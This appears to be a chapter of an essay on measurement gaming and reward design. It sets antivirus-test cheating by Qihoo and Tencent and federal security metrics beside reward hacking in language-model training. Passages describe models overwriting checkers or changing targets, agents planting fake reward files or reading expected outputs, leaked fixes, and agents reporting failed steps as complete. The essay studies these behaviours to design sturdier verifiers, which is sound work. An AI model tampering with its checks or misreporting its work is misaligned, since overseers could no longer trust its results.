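Even a good outcome measure fails if the measured party can influence the reported result. Stumborg and colleagues therefore recommend using data that the measured organization did not generate. Manheim gives the example of nutrition research, where asking people what they ate is easy, but their answers are inaccurate and simple to falsify. Researchers can instead measure food intake or nutrient levels directly.

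A measured party can interfere with a measurement in three ways. It may control the *record* of the result, as when it reports its own score. It may control the *conditions* of the test, such as the tasks, tools and surroundings, as when a security manager chooses the emails for a phishing test. It may also control which *version* of itself the tester sees, as when a restaurant takes more care because it recognizes a critic. These need different remedies, since a tester who has secured the record can still be shown an unrepresentative version of the party.

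The American defense contractor MORSECORP reported its own security score to the Defense Department. In January 2021 it reported 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, an outside firm hired by MORSECORP later found that, as of July 2022, the company had only 22 percent of the required controls in place and a score of −142. In a settlement with the US Department of Justice, MORSECORP accepted responsibility for failing to meet security requirements. It told SecurityWeek that it denies any wrongdoing and now has a score of 110, validated by a third party.

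### The Qihoo case

In independent antivirus testing, a laboratory rather than the vendor records how each product performs. The laboratory runs the product against malicious software, counts what the product detects and publishes the results. In April 2015 three of these laboratories, AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-Test in Germany and Virus Bulletin in the UK, announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them products that behaved differently from the ones its customers used.

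Qihoo's product contained four engines for detecting malicious files. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the laboratories' finding that every version Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. As far as the laboratories could determine, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. Their test data indicated that those settings gave customers considerably weaker protection and probably more false alarms. Customers could change the settings, but most people never do, so most tests use the defaults.

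Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reported that the product Qihoo submitted had tied for first place in AV-Test's latest round of tests on Windows 8.1. The laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

Qihoo denied manipulating the tests. In the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the company said it had clearly declared the configuration when it submitted the software. It said the public version used its own engine because most of its users had phones with little computing power. It also argued that the tests reflected how Westerners use the internet, and withdrew from them.

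The laboratories gave a different account of the disclosure, saying Qihoo confirmed the change of engine only after several requests for specific information. But even if Qihoo had disclosed everything, the published rankings would still have been based on a product most of its customers were not running.

### Testing what customers use

A tester can avoid this problem by obtaining the product as a customer would. The laboratories had taken the software from Qihoo because, as Computerworld reported, it was not widely available outside China. They could have asked someone in China to download a copy and compared it with theirs. However, Qihoo had also posted the altered versions on what the laboratories called "ostensibly public" sections of its websites. A tester therefore needs to find out where customers get the product rather than rely on a link from the vendor.

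Even an authentic copy of a product can detect a test. Within a week of the Qihoo announcement, AV-Test accused another Chinese company, Tencent, of manipulating its speed test, which measures how much an antivirus product slows a computer down. AV-Test's chief executive explained in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that Tencent's product had a list of program names it would not scan. The list included every tool in AV-Test's benchmark, some of them obscure, and grew from month to month to cover the tools in the next benchmark. When AV-Test renamed its tools, Tencent's performance dropped significantly.

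Downloading the product as a customer would not have exposed this, because the changes were in all recent public versions, according to The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015). Tencent said it had broken no rules and asked AV-Test to restore its certifications, China Daily (2015) reported. The renaming is still strong evidence, since a program's name should not affect how long an honest scan takes. Helff and colleagues likewise changed something that should not matter, the names of the trains in their puzzles, and checked whether the score changed.

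The antivirus industry has also written rules for testing. The *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), from the industry standards group AMTSO, specifies what testers and vendors should tell each other and how. Such rules should make it easier to settle disputes over what a vendor declared, but anything a vendor learns about a coming test can also help it prepare.

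### A policy that can edit its own test

A policy in training can also interfere with the record, the conditions and the version being measured. The record is the reward and the program that computes it. The conditions include the problem statement, the test inputs and any information the policy can reach while it works. The version is the program the verifier runs, which may not be the one the designer asked for.

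A model's own report is a poor substitute for a check. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave AI agents long programming projects and examined the agents' final messages. When an agent reported that a step was complete and mentioned no problems, the step still failed its check 57 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for all steps. Such a report was therefore only weak evidence that the step had passed.

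*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model can change the check on its own answer. The task is based on the game Countdown, in which a player combines a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank space for the answer, and another with the program that checks the answer. It returns both files and earns the reward if the returned checker accepts the returned answer.

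Khalifa and colleagues also checked every answer against the original numbers and target. This true reward is exact and takes almost no compute, which is rare outside such games. They kept it out of training and used it only to count hacks.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight small open models directly on the task, and two of them learned to hack. They then gave the models that had not hacked preliminary training on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 percent of these examples were hacks, which remained in the data because the researchers kept every example that passed the editable check. Several of the models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but one eight-billion-parameter Llama model still did not.

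In the final evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had seen the examples, hacked in 96.3 percent of its attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model, which had learned to hack without them, did so in 60.7 percent. These rates are for when the models always produced their most probable output. With random sampling, the rates were 85.0 and 60.0 percent.

The two models hacked in different ways. The larger one almost always replaced the checker with a program that accepts anything. The smaller one left the checker alone and changed the problem. In one case it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, which can be done with 83 − 96/6 − 10. Instead, it found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175 and changed the target to 175.

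Locking only the checker would have stopped the larger model but not the smaller one, so a verifier also needs its own copy of the problem. Comparing the returned files with the originals would catch both hacks without requiring the right answer. Khalifa and colleagues propose this comparison as an easy way to trigger a penalty. In their experiments, penalties for hacking kept the larger model's hacking rate below 20 percent while its honest performance continued to improve. Removing the hacks from the worked examples kept hacking near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems, the best result of any remedy they tried.

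The setup made tampering unusually easy. The models were told to return edited versions of both files and that only a passing test would earn a reward. The hacking rates show that a policy can come to rely almost entirely on tampering when nothing prevents it, but they are not an estimate of how often models tamper in ordinary training.

### Verifiers that treat the work as hostile

Protecting the verifier from tampering is harder when the policy writes a program, because the verifier has to run that program to judge it. The verifiers in Multi-step SWE are designed for this situation. The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which an agent extends its own earlier code and is graded after each step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it for four later versions of the language.

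1. The test system copies the agent's files into a separate container, an isolated environment with its own verifier.
2. The verifier ignores any finished program among those files and builds a new one from the agent's source code.
3. It builds and runs this program under a restricted user account, which cannot write to the reward file or read the expected outputs.
4. It tests the program, mostly on cases the agent has not seen. If the task is to make code faster, the verifier generates the inputs during grading and uses different ones to check correctness and speed.
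5. It shuts down all the agent's processes and then computes the reward. A failed build, a missing test or a timeout earns zero, so the agent gains nothing by preventing tests from running.

Zeng and colleagues added several defenses after their own attacks beat early versions of the verifiers. The table sorts five of these attacks by what the submitted work controlled.

| What the submission controlled | Attack that worked | Defense |
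|---|---|---|
| Record | A background process wrote a reward of 1 into the reward file | The score travels through a channel the agent can't write to |
| Record | A planted component reported every test as passed | The verifier loads its own test runner first |
| Conditions | A program read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases | Only the administrator account can read the outputs |
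| Conditions | A program stored answers to repeated inputs and appeared 194 times faster, against 38 for the reference solution | Inputs change slightly on every timed call |
| Version | A thin wrapper ran the official software, hidden in a compressed file | The verifier scans all the agent's files for official code, including inside compressed files |

The last attack closely resembles what Qihoo did, since the submission earned its score with somebody else's engine. Rebuilding from source prevents an agent from submitting a finished program that doesn't match its code, but it didn't stop this attack. The additional scan was necessary because the official software unpacked itself during the build.

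It is not yet clear how well these defenses would hold up in training. Zeng and colleagues tested nine finished models with four runs per task, or 2,484 runs in total. The models did not learn from their scores. Training would involve far more attempts, and the policy would adjust to its reward throughout.

### Answers that leak through the environment

A policy can also cheat without touching the verifier, by finding the answer instead of working it out. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this problem in the team's training of coding models. Many of the training tasks come from GitHub. The team takes a bug that programmers have already fixed, restores the code to its state before the fix, and asks the model to fix it. The original fix may still be in the project's history, and it is usually on the internet.

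The team deleted the project's later history and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. It then reviewed how one of its models behaved in this hardened environment. The model passed the tests in 60.0 percent of all attempts. The pass rate was lower when it searched the project's history (56.6 percent) or tampered with the testing machinery (41.5 percent), but higher when it retrieved a ready-made solution (72.3 percent), which happened in 4.3 percent of all attempts.

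The team concludes that hardening the environment reduced the advantage models gained from several known leaks but did not stop them from looking for answers. That is plausible, but these success rates are weak evidence that the advantage shrank. Models tend to take shortcuts on harder problems, so attempts involving tampering might have a low success rate even if tampering helped. Comparing success rates on the same tasks before and after hardening would be more informative.

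To deal with the remaining leaks, the team added a monitor that examines the commands, network connections and files in each attempt and penalizes suspicious behavior. Reviewers regularly looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. On three sets of test problems, the average share of attempts that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6 percent without monitored training to 0.6 percent with it. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. The overall pass rate, the sum of these two shares, fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent, so someone looking only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more.

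These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the monitor that supplied the penalty also counted the hacks. If the policy learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses, those hacks would not be counted. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but a measure kept out of training would be better evidence.

The Qwen Team encountered a related problem when it used AI judges to grade web pages. When a judge looked at the source code or fixed screenshots, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that tested the page by clicking and typing in a real browser gave better results, and code length stayed stable. The policy still wrote everything that this judge examined, but padding the code did not make the page work better.

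### What isolation costs and what it leaves open

Separating the measured party from the measurement takes much less work in software than in an organization. The antivirus laboratories had to investigate Qihoo's products and question the company repeatedly, while a training program can copy, rebuild and test every attempt automatically. A policy also can't refuse an inspection or withdraw from the tests, as Qihoo did. Designers should therefore routinely keep the reward file, the checker and the original problem out of the policy's reach.

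Isolation alone protects only the record. Controlling the conditions takes more work and can conflict with the task, since some programming jobs need internet access. Zeng and colleagues left the public network open in 13 of their 69 tasks for projects that had to move to newer software.

Isolating a measure does not help if it covers the wrong thing. After training on Countdown-Code, one of Khalifa and colleagues' models had to write a function that finds a number's largest divisor other than itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the correct answer was 1 each time. The model wrote a function that always returns 1. That function would have passed even a perfectly protected verifier if it ran only those two tests.

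Tests can also reject good work. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI review of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems. The review flagged 61.1 percent of the sampled tasks because their tests might fail valid solutions. Qihoo made a similar complaint about the antivirus tests, saying the laboratories counted popular Chinese add-ons as malicious when they were legitimate. Testing the version of Qihoo's product that its customers used would have made the results accurate for that software, but it would not have settled whether the add-ons belonged in the test.

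## Using several measures at once

A well-protected verifier can still check too little. The function that always returned 1 passed because both test numbers were prime, and a third test on the number 12 would have exposed it. More generally, adding measures might help because a second measure can cover part of the goal that the first one ignores. Also, when several measures estimate the same thing imperfectly, their errors may cancel.

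### Covering more of the goal

An antivirus product that flags every file detects 100 percent of the malicious ones, so a detection rate means little without a count of the harmless files flagged. Verifiers should likewise be measured on both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several candidate verifiers with a panel of three stronger models. On medical answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest rate of wrong rejections, at 1.0 percent of its judgments, but by far the highest rate of wrong acceptances, at 37.1 percent. For GPT-5, the figures were 3.0 and 4.4 percent.

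Measuring only part of a job can also make the rest of it worse, as in the 1991 model by Holmström and Milgrom that Wang and Huang built on. Suppose a technician can spend each hour either patching or watching the network for intruders. On a fixed salary, the technician has no financial reason to prefer one task and can divide the time as the manager asks. If the company then pays $5 per patch, and a patch takes an hour, the technician gives up $5 for every hour spent watching, and a larger bonus would increase that loss.

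The employer can measure both tasks or pay less for the one that is easy to measure. If an important task can't be measured at all, a fixed salary may be the best contract. The employer can also split the job, so that one person does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary. A policy has no equivalent of a salaried employee's willingness to do as asked, because training responds only to the reward. The nearest substitute is the penalty for diverging from the original model, which limits changes in qualities that nobody measures.

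Manheim applies the same reasoning to schools. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education don't affect it. Adding even a crude measure of time spent on art reduces the pressure to drop the subject. But extra tests don't help if students can cheat on all of them in the same way.

Extra measures also add little if they all reward the same kind of behavior, as Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs illustrate. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, with about 26 weighted criteria on average. A verifier model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results but was not used to compute the reward.

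Even with a good verifier, the medical answers got worse in ways the rubrics barely covered. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

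About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. The policy could therefore gain most by adding content, much as the technician could by patching. This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by retraining with more balanced rubrics.

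### What averaging does to errors

Suppose that *n* measures estimate the same quality. Each has an error with spread *s* (its standard deviation), and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The error of their average then has spread

s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

Four measures with independent errors (r = 0) halve the spread. At r = 0.5, four measures reduce it only to 0.79*s*, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.71*s*. By the same formula, n measures reduce the spread as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so four measures with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent measures.

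AI judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Some items are hard for everyone, but Kohli's adjustments for difficulty explained less than a seventh of the gap between 72 and 94 percent.

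More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so they gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

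Independence alone, however, doesn't make a panel more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was 91.5 percent accurate, slightly below the 93.3 percent for a majority vote of the three leading models.

### How optimization finds a shared flaw

The averaging formula describes errors on typical answers, but training favors answers that the measures overrate. Suppose four verifiers each wrongly accept 5 percent of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all four accept about one bad answer in 160,000 (0.05⁴). Now suppose 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a shared flaw, such as giving credit to any answer that mentions the right topic. Then at least 2 percent of bad answers get past all four verifiers, and would also get past a hundred verifiers with the same flaw.

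A 2 percent error rate may be acceptable for grading a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy can learn to exploit the errors. If a policy makes sixteen attempts at a problem it can't solve, there is a 28 percent chance that at least one attempt passes all four verifiers through the shared flaw. If the verifiers' errors were independent, the chance would be about one in 10,000. Training strongly reinforces a lone success, so later attempts use the flaw more often.

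How soon a policy exploits a flaw also depends on how often the policy encounters it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combined the rate at which a judge accepts a bad pattern with the rate at which the policy produces it. In all 12 cases, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest combined score. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much a score can overstate quality when someone generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from several judges. If enormous errors are sufficiently rare, the overstatement is at most *v*√(2 ln K) on average, apart from any constant bias, where *v* is the spread of the averaged error. With one judge and 16 answers, this limit is about 2.4*s*. Four judges with r = 0.5 reach the same limit at 84 answers,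 and four independent judges reach it at 65,536. Correlated judges therefore give little protection against a longer search compared with independent ones. The result doesn't generally cover training, where a policy can learn to produce the answers that the judges misjudge.

They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores match those that perfect judges would give if long answers really were that much better. Comparing the judges' scores therefore exposes an error only when the judges disagree, and they may all be wrong even when they agree.

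### Average, minimum or a pass on each

A designer with several measures still has to combine them into one reward. The table compares three rules for doing this with four measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The poor answer deserves 0.4 on every measure, but the policy hacks one measure and scores 1 on it. The good answer deserves 0.9 on every measure, but one measure mistakenly scores it 0.2. The last rule gives a reward of 1 if every score is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise.

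| Rule | Poor answer, before and after hacking one measure | Good answer, before and after one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.90 → 0.73 |
| Minimum | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.20 |
| Required pass on each | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

Averaging rewards each hack separately, so a policy can learn them one at a time. After three hacks, the poor answer scores 0.85, more than the good answer with one mistaken score. Choosing one measure at random for each attempt gives the same reward as averaging in the long run. Under the other two rules, the first three hacks add no reward, so training has nothing to reinforce until a single attempt contains all four. If all four measures share a flaw, a single hack that exploits it is enough to defeat every rule.

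The stricter rules protect less well when the measures cover different parts of the goal. Suppose a program scores 0.9 each for correctness, speed and readability but deserves 0.2 for security. Hacking the security check to score 1 raises the program's average from 0.73 to 0.93, its minimum from 0.2 to 0.9 and its pass-or-fail reward from 0 to 1. A strict rule therefore works well only if every check is strong, because hacking the one check that an answer fails can produce the full reward. The average, however, gives this insecure program 0.73 even without hacking, the same as a sound program that received one low score by mistake.

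Strict rules also reject more good work. If each of four verifiers independently rejects 5 percent of good work, a rule that requires all four to accept rejects 18.5 percent of it. If they all made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 5 percent. Independence thus reduces false acceptances under this rule but increases false rejections. Requiring three passes out of four is a useful compromise. If each verifier also independently accepts 5 percent of bad work, this rule rejects 1.4 percent of good answers and accepts about one in 2,000 bad ones.

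False rejections do more harm when they are concentrated in one type of work. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that one of the models, a Llama, answered correctly before training. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to 98 percent of new questions about former capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked those words, it gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had declined.

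A majority vote of five equally strict judges barely helped, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. The vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models later refused to name 85 and 95 percent of the capitals they had known. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, so a designer who adopts a strict rule should measure false rejections separately for each type of task.

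### Evidence from training

Researchers tried combining reward models well before AI judges became common in training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared using the models' average score, their minimum score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. It noted that the average doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a single model that overestimates reward, while the minimum can be cautious enough to hurt performance.

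*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examined how different the reward models in a group need to be. The researchers trained five language models from scratch with different random starting points, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. But when the researchers selected answers that one reward model scored highly, reward models built on a different language model scored them much lower.

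Eisenstein and colleagues tested combining reward models built on different language models. They generated many candidate summaries of Reddit posts and kept the one with the highest score. According to a larger reward model, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five built on different ones raised it to 90 percent. How the scores were combined mattered less, and averaging usually did as well as any other method.

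The reward models in these groups still shared flaws. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the average of five reward models, the share of its answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent, the rate in the human preference data, to roughly 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. In each case, all five reward models gave the changed outputs higher scores.

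Later work has produced similar results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluators made the reward smoother, but the reward still kept rising after accuracy on grade-school mathematics had begun to fall, as it did with a single evaluator. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with two AI judges. The model scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, when trained on the average of the judges' scores, and 0.338 when trained with the better judge alone. The researchers then assigned the average reward for the group to the roughly 5 percent of attempts on which the judges disagreed most, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged those attempts. The score rose to 0.347. The gain over the better judge is small, and the method cannot catch errors on which both judges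 agree.

The rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that a better verifier can matter more than additional measures. They ran the same training with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
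| Wrong acceptances before training, medical and science | 10.3% and 19.8% | 4.8% and 5.5% |
| Wrong rejections before training, medical and science | 6.8% and 4.4% | 3.2% and 2.4% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, medical | peaked at 0.293, then fell to 0.277 | rose to 0.316 |

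Before training, the weak verifier wrongly accepted work in only about 10 percent of its medical judgments, yet most new credits were eventually wrong. Its reward kept rising after the panel's scores had stopped improving. The strong verifier led to about a seventh as many wrong credits, but the mistakes were of the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied what it required, or covered a related topic instead. Using the two together would probably have left many of these mistakes, though the verifiers may not have erred on the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

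### Testing whether the errors differ

Using several measures works in reward design only if the measures make different errors, and using judges from different companies doesn't ensure that. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, while Google's models had 0.40 among themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between two different kinds of judging model. A judge can also share errors with the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that marked wrong answers as right because they would have given the same answers, and that gave especially generous grades to models from their own provider.

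A designer can test for shared errors by collecting answers known to be bad and measuring the fraction that pass every measure. If the measures' errors were independent, that fraction would be close to the product of their individual false-positive rates. If all the measures accept the same 2 percent of bad answers, a sample of 150 bad answers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample should include answers from a policy trained on the measures, because measures that look equally good on ordinary answers can behave very differently after optimization.

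Correlations between pairs of measures cannot replace a count of how often all the measures fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 language models and found that all 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent represents only 17 problems, but Chen also proves that the rate of joint failure can differ even when the pairwise correlations are the same.

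Another test is to train a policy briefly against one measure while recording the others and a trusted check. If a second measure rises with the first while the trusted check stays flat, the two probably share a flaw. If the second measure also stays flat, it would probably have blocked the policy's exploit of the first. The designer can run this test on a copy of the policy and then delete the copy.

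Measures are more likely to have different errors if they get their information in different ways. Four security figures that an IT department reports about itself can all be wrong for the same reason, but an outside penetration test doesn't rely on the department's records. Similarly, running a program gets information about the code in a different way from having a model read it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that judges share a weakness for plausible answers, and that adding more varied judges doesn't remove it. For questions with a definite answer, it recommends making a judge commit to its own answer before it considers the policy's.

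All these tests depend on the trusted check. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in its labels look exactly like an error shared by all the judges, so the test exaggerates the problem. If the check has the same flaw as the measures, the test misses it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to fool the stronger judge that was meant to check the results. For open-ended work, at least some of the trusted labels should therefore come from human experts.

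## Rotating measures and auditing at random

If a set of measures never changes, the party being measured has time to find its flaws. Organizations vary what they check in three ways. With a *published rotation*, they check different things in different years, on a public schedule. With a *random choice of measure*, they randomly select which of several measures will count. With a *random audit*, they apply the usual measure to everyone, but also examine a few randomly chosen cases thoroughly and punish any cheating they find.

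### The federal rotation

The US inspectors general who rate agencies' security programs rotate their metrics on a published schedule. OMB's deputy director for management announced the rotation in *Fiscal Year 2021-2022 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Miller, 2021). Inspectors would evaluate a core group of metrics every year and half of the rest in each year of a two-year cycle. CISA's *FY 2023-2024 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2023) labels each metric as core, 2023 or 2024. An agency reading the list in February 2023 could see that its method of ranking systems by importance was not due to be rated until the following year.

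Preventing gaming was not among the stated reasons. Miller wanted agencies to move towards continuous assessment, and also moved the inspectors' deadline from October to July so that their findings could inform the next budget. CISA's guidance adds that threats and technology were changing faster each year and that the new arrangement would be more flexible. Chris DeRusha, the federal chief information security officer, said in Federal News Network's *DeRusha says new 2023 cyber metrics reflect agility needed in today’s environment* that the core metrics covered capabilities that "stop bad actors in their tracks".

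The schedule would be a weak defense against gaming anyway, because an agency could neglect a metric in its off year. The damage is limited partly because much security work lasts. An agency that builds an inventory of its systems for one evaluation still has most of it a year later. Inspectors also kept their authority to evaluate any system whenever they see a need, which limits the damage further.

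For fiscal 2025, CISA listed five new supplemental metrics, on governance and on "zero trust" (designing networks to trust no person or device by default), instead of returning to the 2023 half as planned. Inspectors used the same set again in fiscal 2026. In the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), outside evaluators assessed a small agency on 20 core and 5 supplemental metrics for the year ending March 31, 2026. The agency averaged 3.82 on the core metrics and 4.22 on the supplemental ones, so the choice of supplemental metrics can affect how close a program comes to level 4, OMB's threshold for effective security.

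Changing the metrics makes it harder to compare one year with another. In CISA's worked example, an agency scores 3, 4 and 3 on three supplemental metrics in 2023, an average of 3.3, and then 4 and 3 on two different ones in 2024, an average of 3.5. The increase isn't evidence of improvement, because the two averages cover different metrics. The scoring method also changed in 2023, when inspectors began averaging the ratings in each area instead of using the most common one. In the same example, core ratings of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4 would have produced a score of 4 under the old method but produce 3.6 under the new one. The core metrics are easier to follow over time because they recur every year, although OMB has revised some of them too.

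### How often to audit

Suppose that gaming a measure gains a department *g* if nobody notices and costs it *F* if an audit catches it, both compared with working honestly. If an audit happens with probability *p*, the department's expected gain from gaming is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*

Gaming a measure has no expected benefit once the probability of being caught, *p*, reaches *g*/(*g* + *F*), where *g* is the gain from undetected gaming and *F* is the penalty for being caught. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, this threshold is 10 percent. An auditor who can check only 5 percent of cases needs to raise the penalty to 190. If audits detect only half of the gaming they examine, the auditor has to check 20 percent of cases at the original penalty.

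Organizations can't go far toward very rare audits with enormous penalties, even though the formula seems to favor them. Penalties are limited because an employer can dismiss someone only once and a contractor can go bankrupt. Auditors also make mistakes, and a penalty large enough to make up for very rare checks would ruin the occasional honest department they wrongly accuse.

### When to announce what will be checked

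Auditors must also decide whether to say in advance what they will check. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) studied this choice using the example of police who want to deter speeding but can't watch the whole road.

Suppose the road is 100 miles long and the police can watch 10 of them. A driver who is caught loses $90. If the police keep their positions secret, each mile has a 10 percent chance of being watched. For a driver who gains $5 a mile from speeding, speeding no longer pays once that chance reaches 5/95, or about 5 percent. This driver obeys the limit on all 100 miles if the positions are secret, but only on the 10 watched miles if they are announced. For a driver who gains $20 a mile, the chance would have to reach 20/110, or about 18 percent. Secret patrols don't deter this driver anywhere, while announced patrols do on the 10 watched miles.

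Lazear applies this to exams. Students who find learning easy will study the whole subject if any of it might come up. For students who find learning hard, the chance that a particular topic appears may be too small to justify studying it. These students would then learn very little, so it is better to teach to the test by announcing exactly what the exam will cover.

By this reasoning, publishing the federal metrics may make sense for agencies short of money and staff. But the example treats each mile separately, whereas a department with a fixed number of hours would make time for announced checks by doing less of the work that nobody checks.

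Enforcers can also disclose part of their plan and keep the rest secret. If the police announce that all 10 patrols will be somewhere on a particular 50-mile stretch, the chance of being watched there rises to 20 percent, which deters even the driver who gains $20. An inspector can likewise announce that this year's audit will cover access controls, then choose the systems to test at random.

An announcement has no such effect on a policy unless it appears in the policy's instructions. The next section considers how long a measure can stay secret from a policy.

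### Why random choice works like averaging

Stumborg and colleagues recommend randomizing measures over time, but random choice by itself gives almost no protection in training, even if the policy never knows which measure is coming.

Suppose that training picks one of *n* measures for each attempt, choosing measure *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and that the policy can't see the choice. The expected reward for an attempt is

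*q*₁M₁ + *q*₂M₂ + … + *q*ₙMₙ

If the designer picks a measure at random for each attempt, the expected reward is the average of the measures, weighted by their probabilities of being picked. Training makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward, so over many attempts it changes the policy as if the designer had used this weighted average every time. Training therefore still reinforces a hack that raises the average.

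Picking one verifier at random gives the same expected reward as averaging all of them, but with more noise. An answer that passes two of four verifiers always earns 0.5 under averaging. With random choice, it earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so estimating its average reward with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 100 attempts. Random choice does save computation, since only one verifier has to run.

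People respond differently because most of them dislike risk. Suppose a department can game measure A, earning its manager a $10,000 bonus if A counts but nothing if measure B does. Honest work earns $4,500 on either measure. If the bonus depends on the average of the two, the manager has a reason to game, because gaming pays $5,000 and honest work pays $4,500. If a coin toss decides which measure counts, gaming still pays $5,000 on average, but many managers would prefer a certain $4,500 to an even chance of getting nothing. A policy trained to maximize expected reward would choose gaming in both cases. A designer who wants a policy to be as cautious as that manager can reward the lower of the two scores, which makes honest work the better choice without adding noise.

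Organizations also adapt slowly. A department may need months to learn how to game a new measure, and the measure may have changed by then. But training optimizes a policy against every measure in the pool, so the policy can learn a separate way to game each one.

### What normalization changes

Choosing a measure at random is no longer equivalent to averaging the measures when training normalizes rewards within a group of attempts, as in the method described earlier. Dividing by the group's standard deviation discards information about the size of the differences between rewards.

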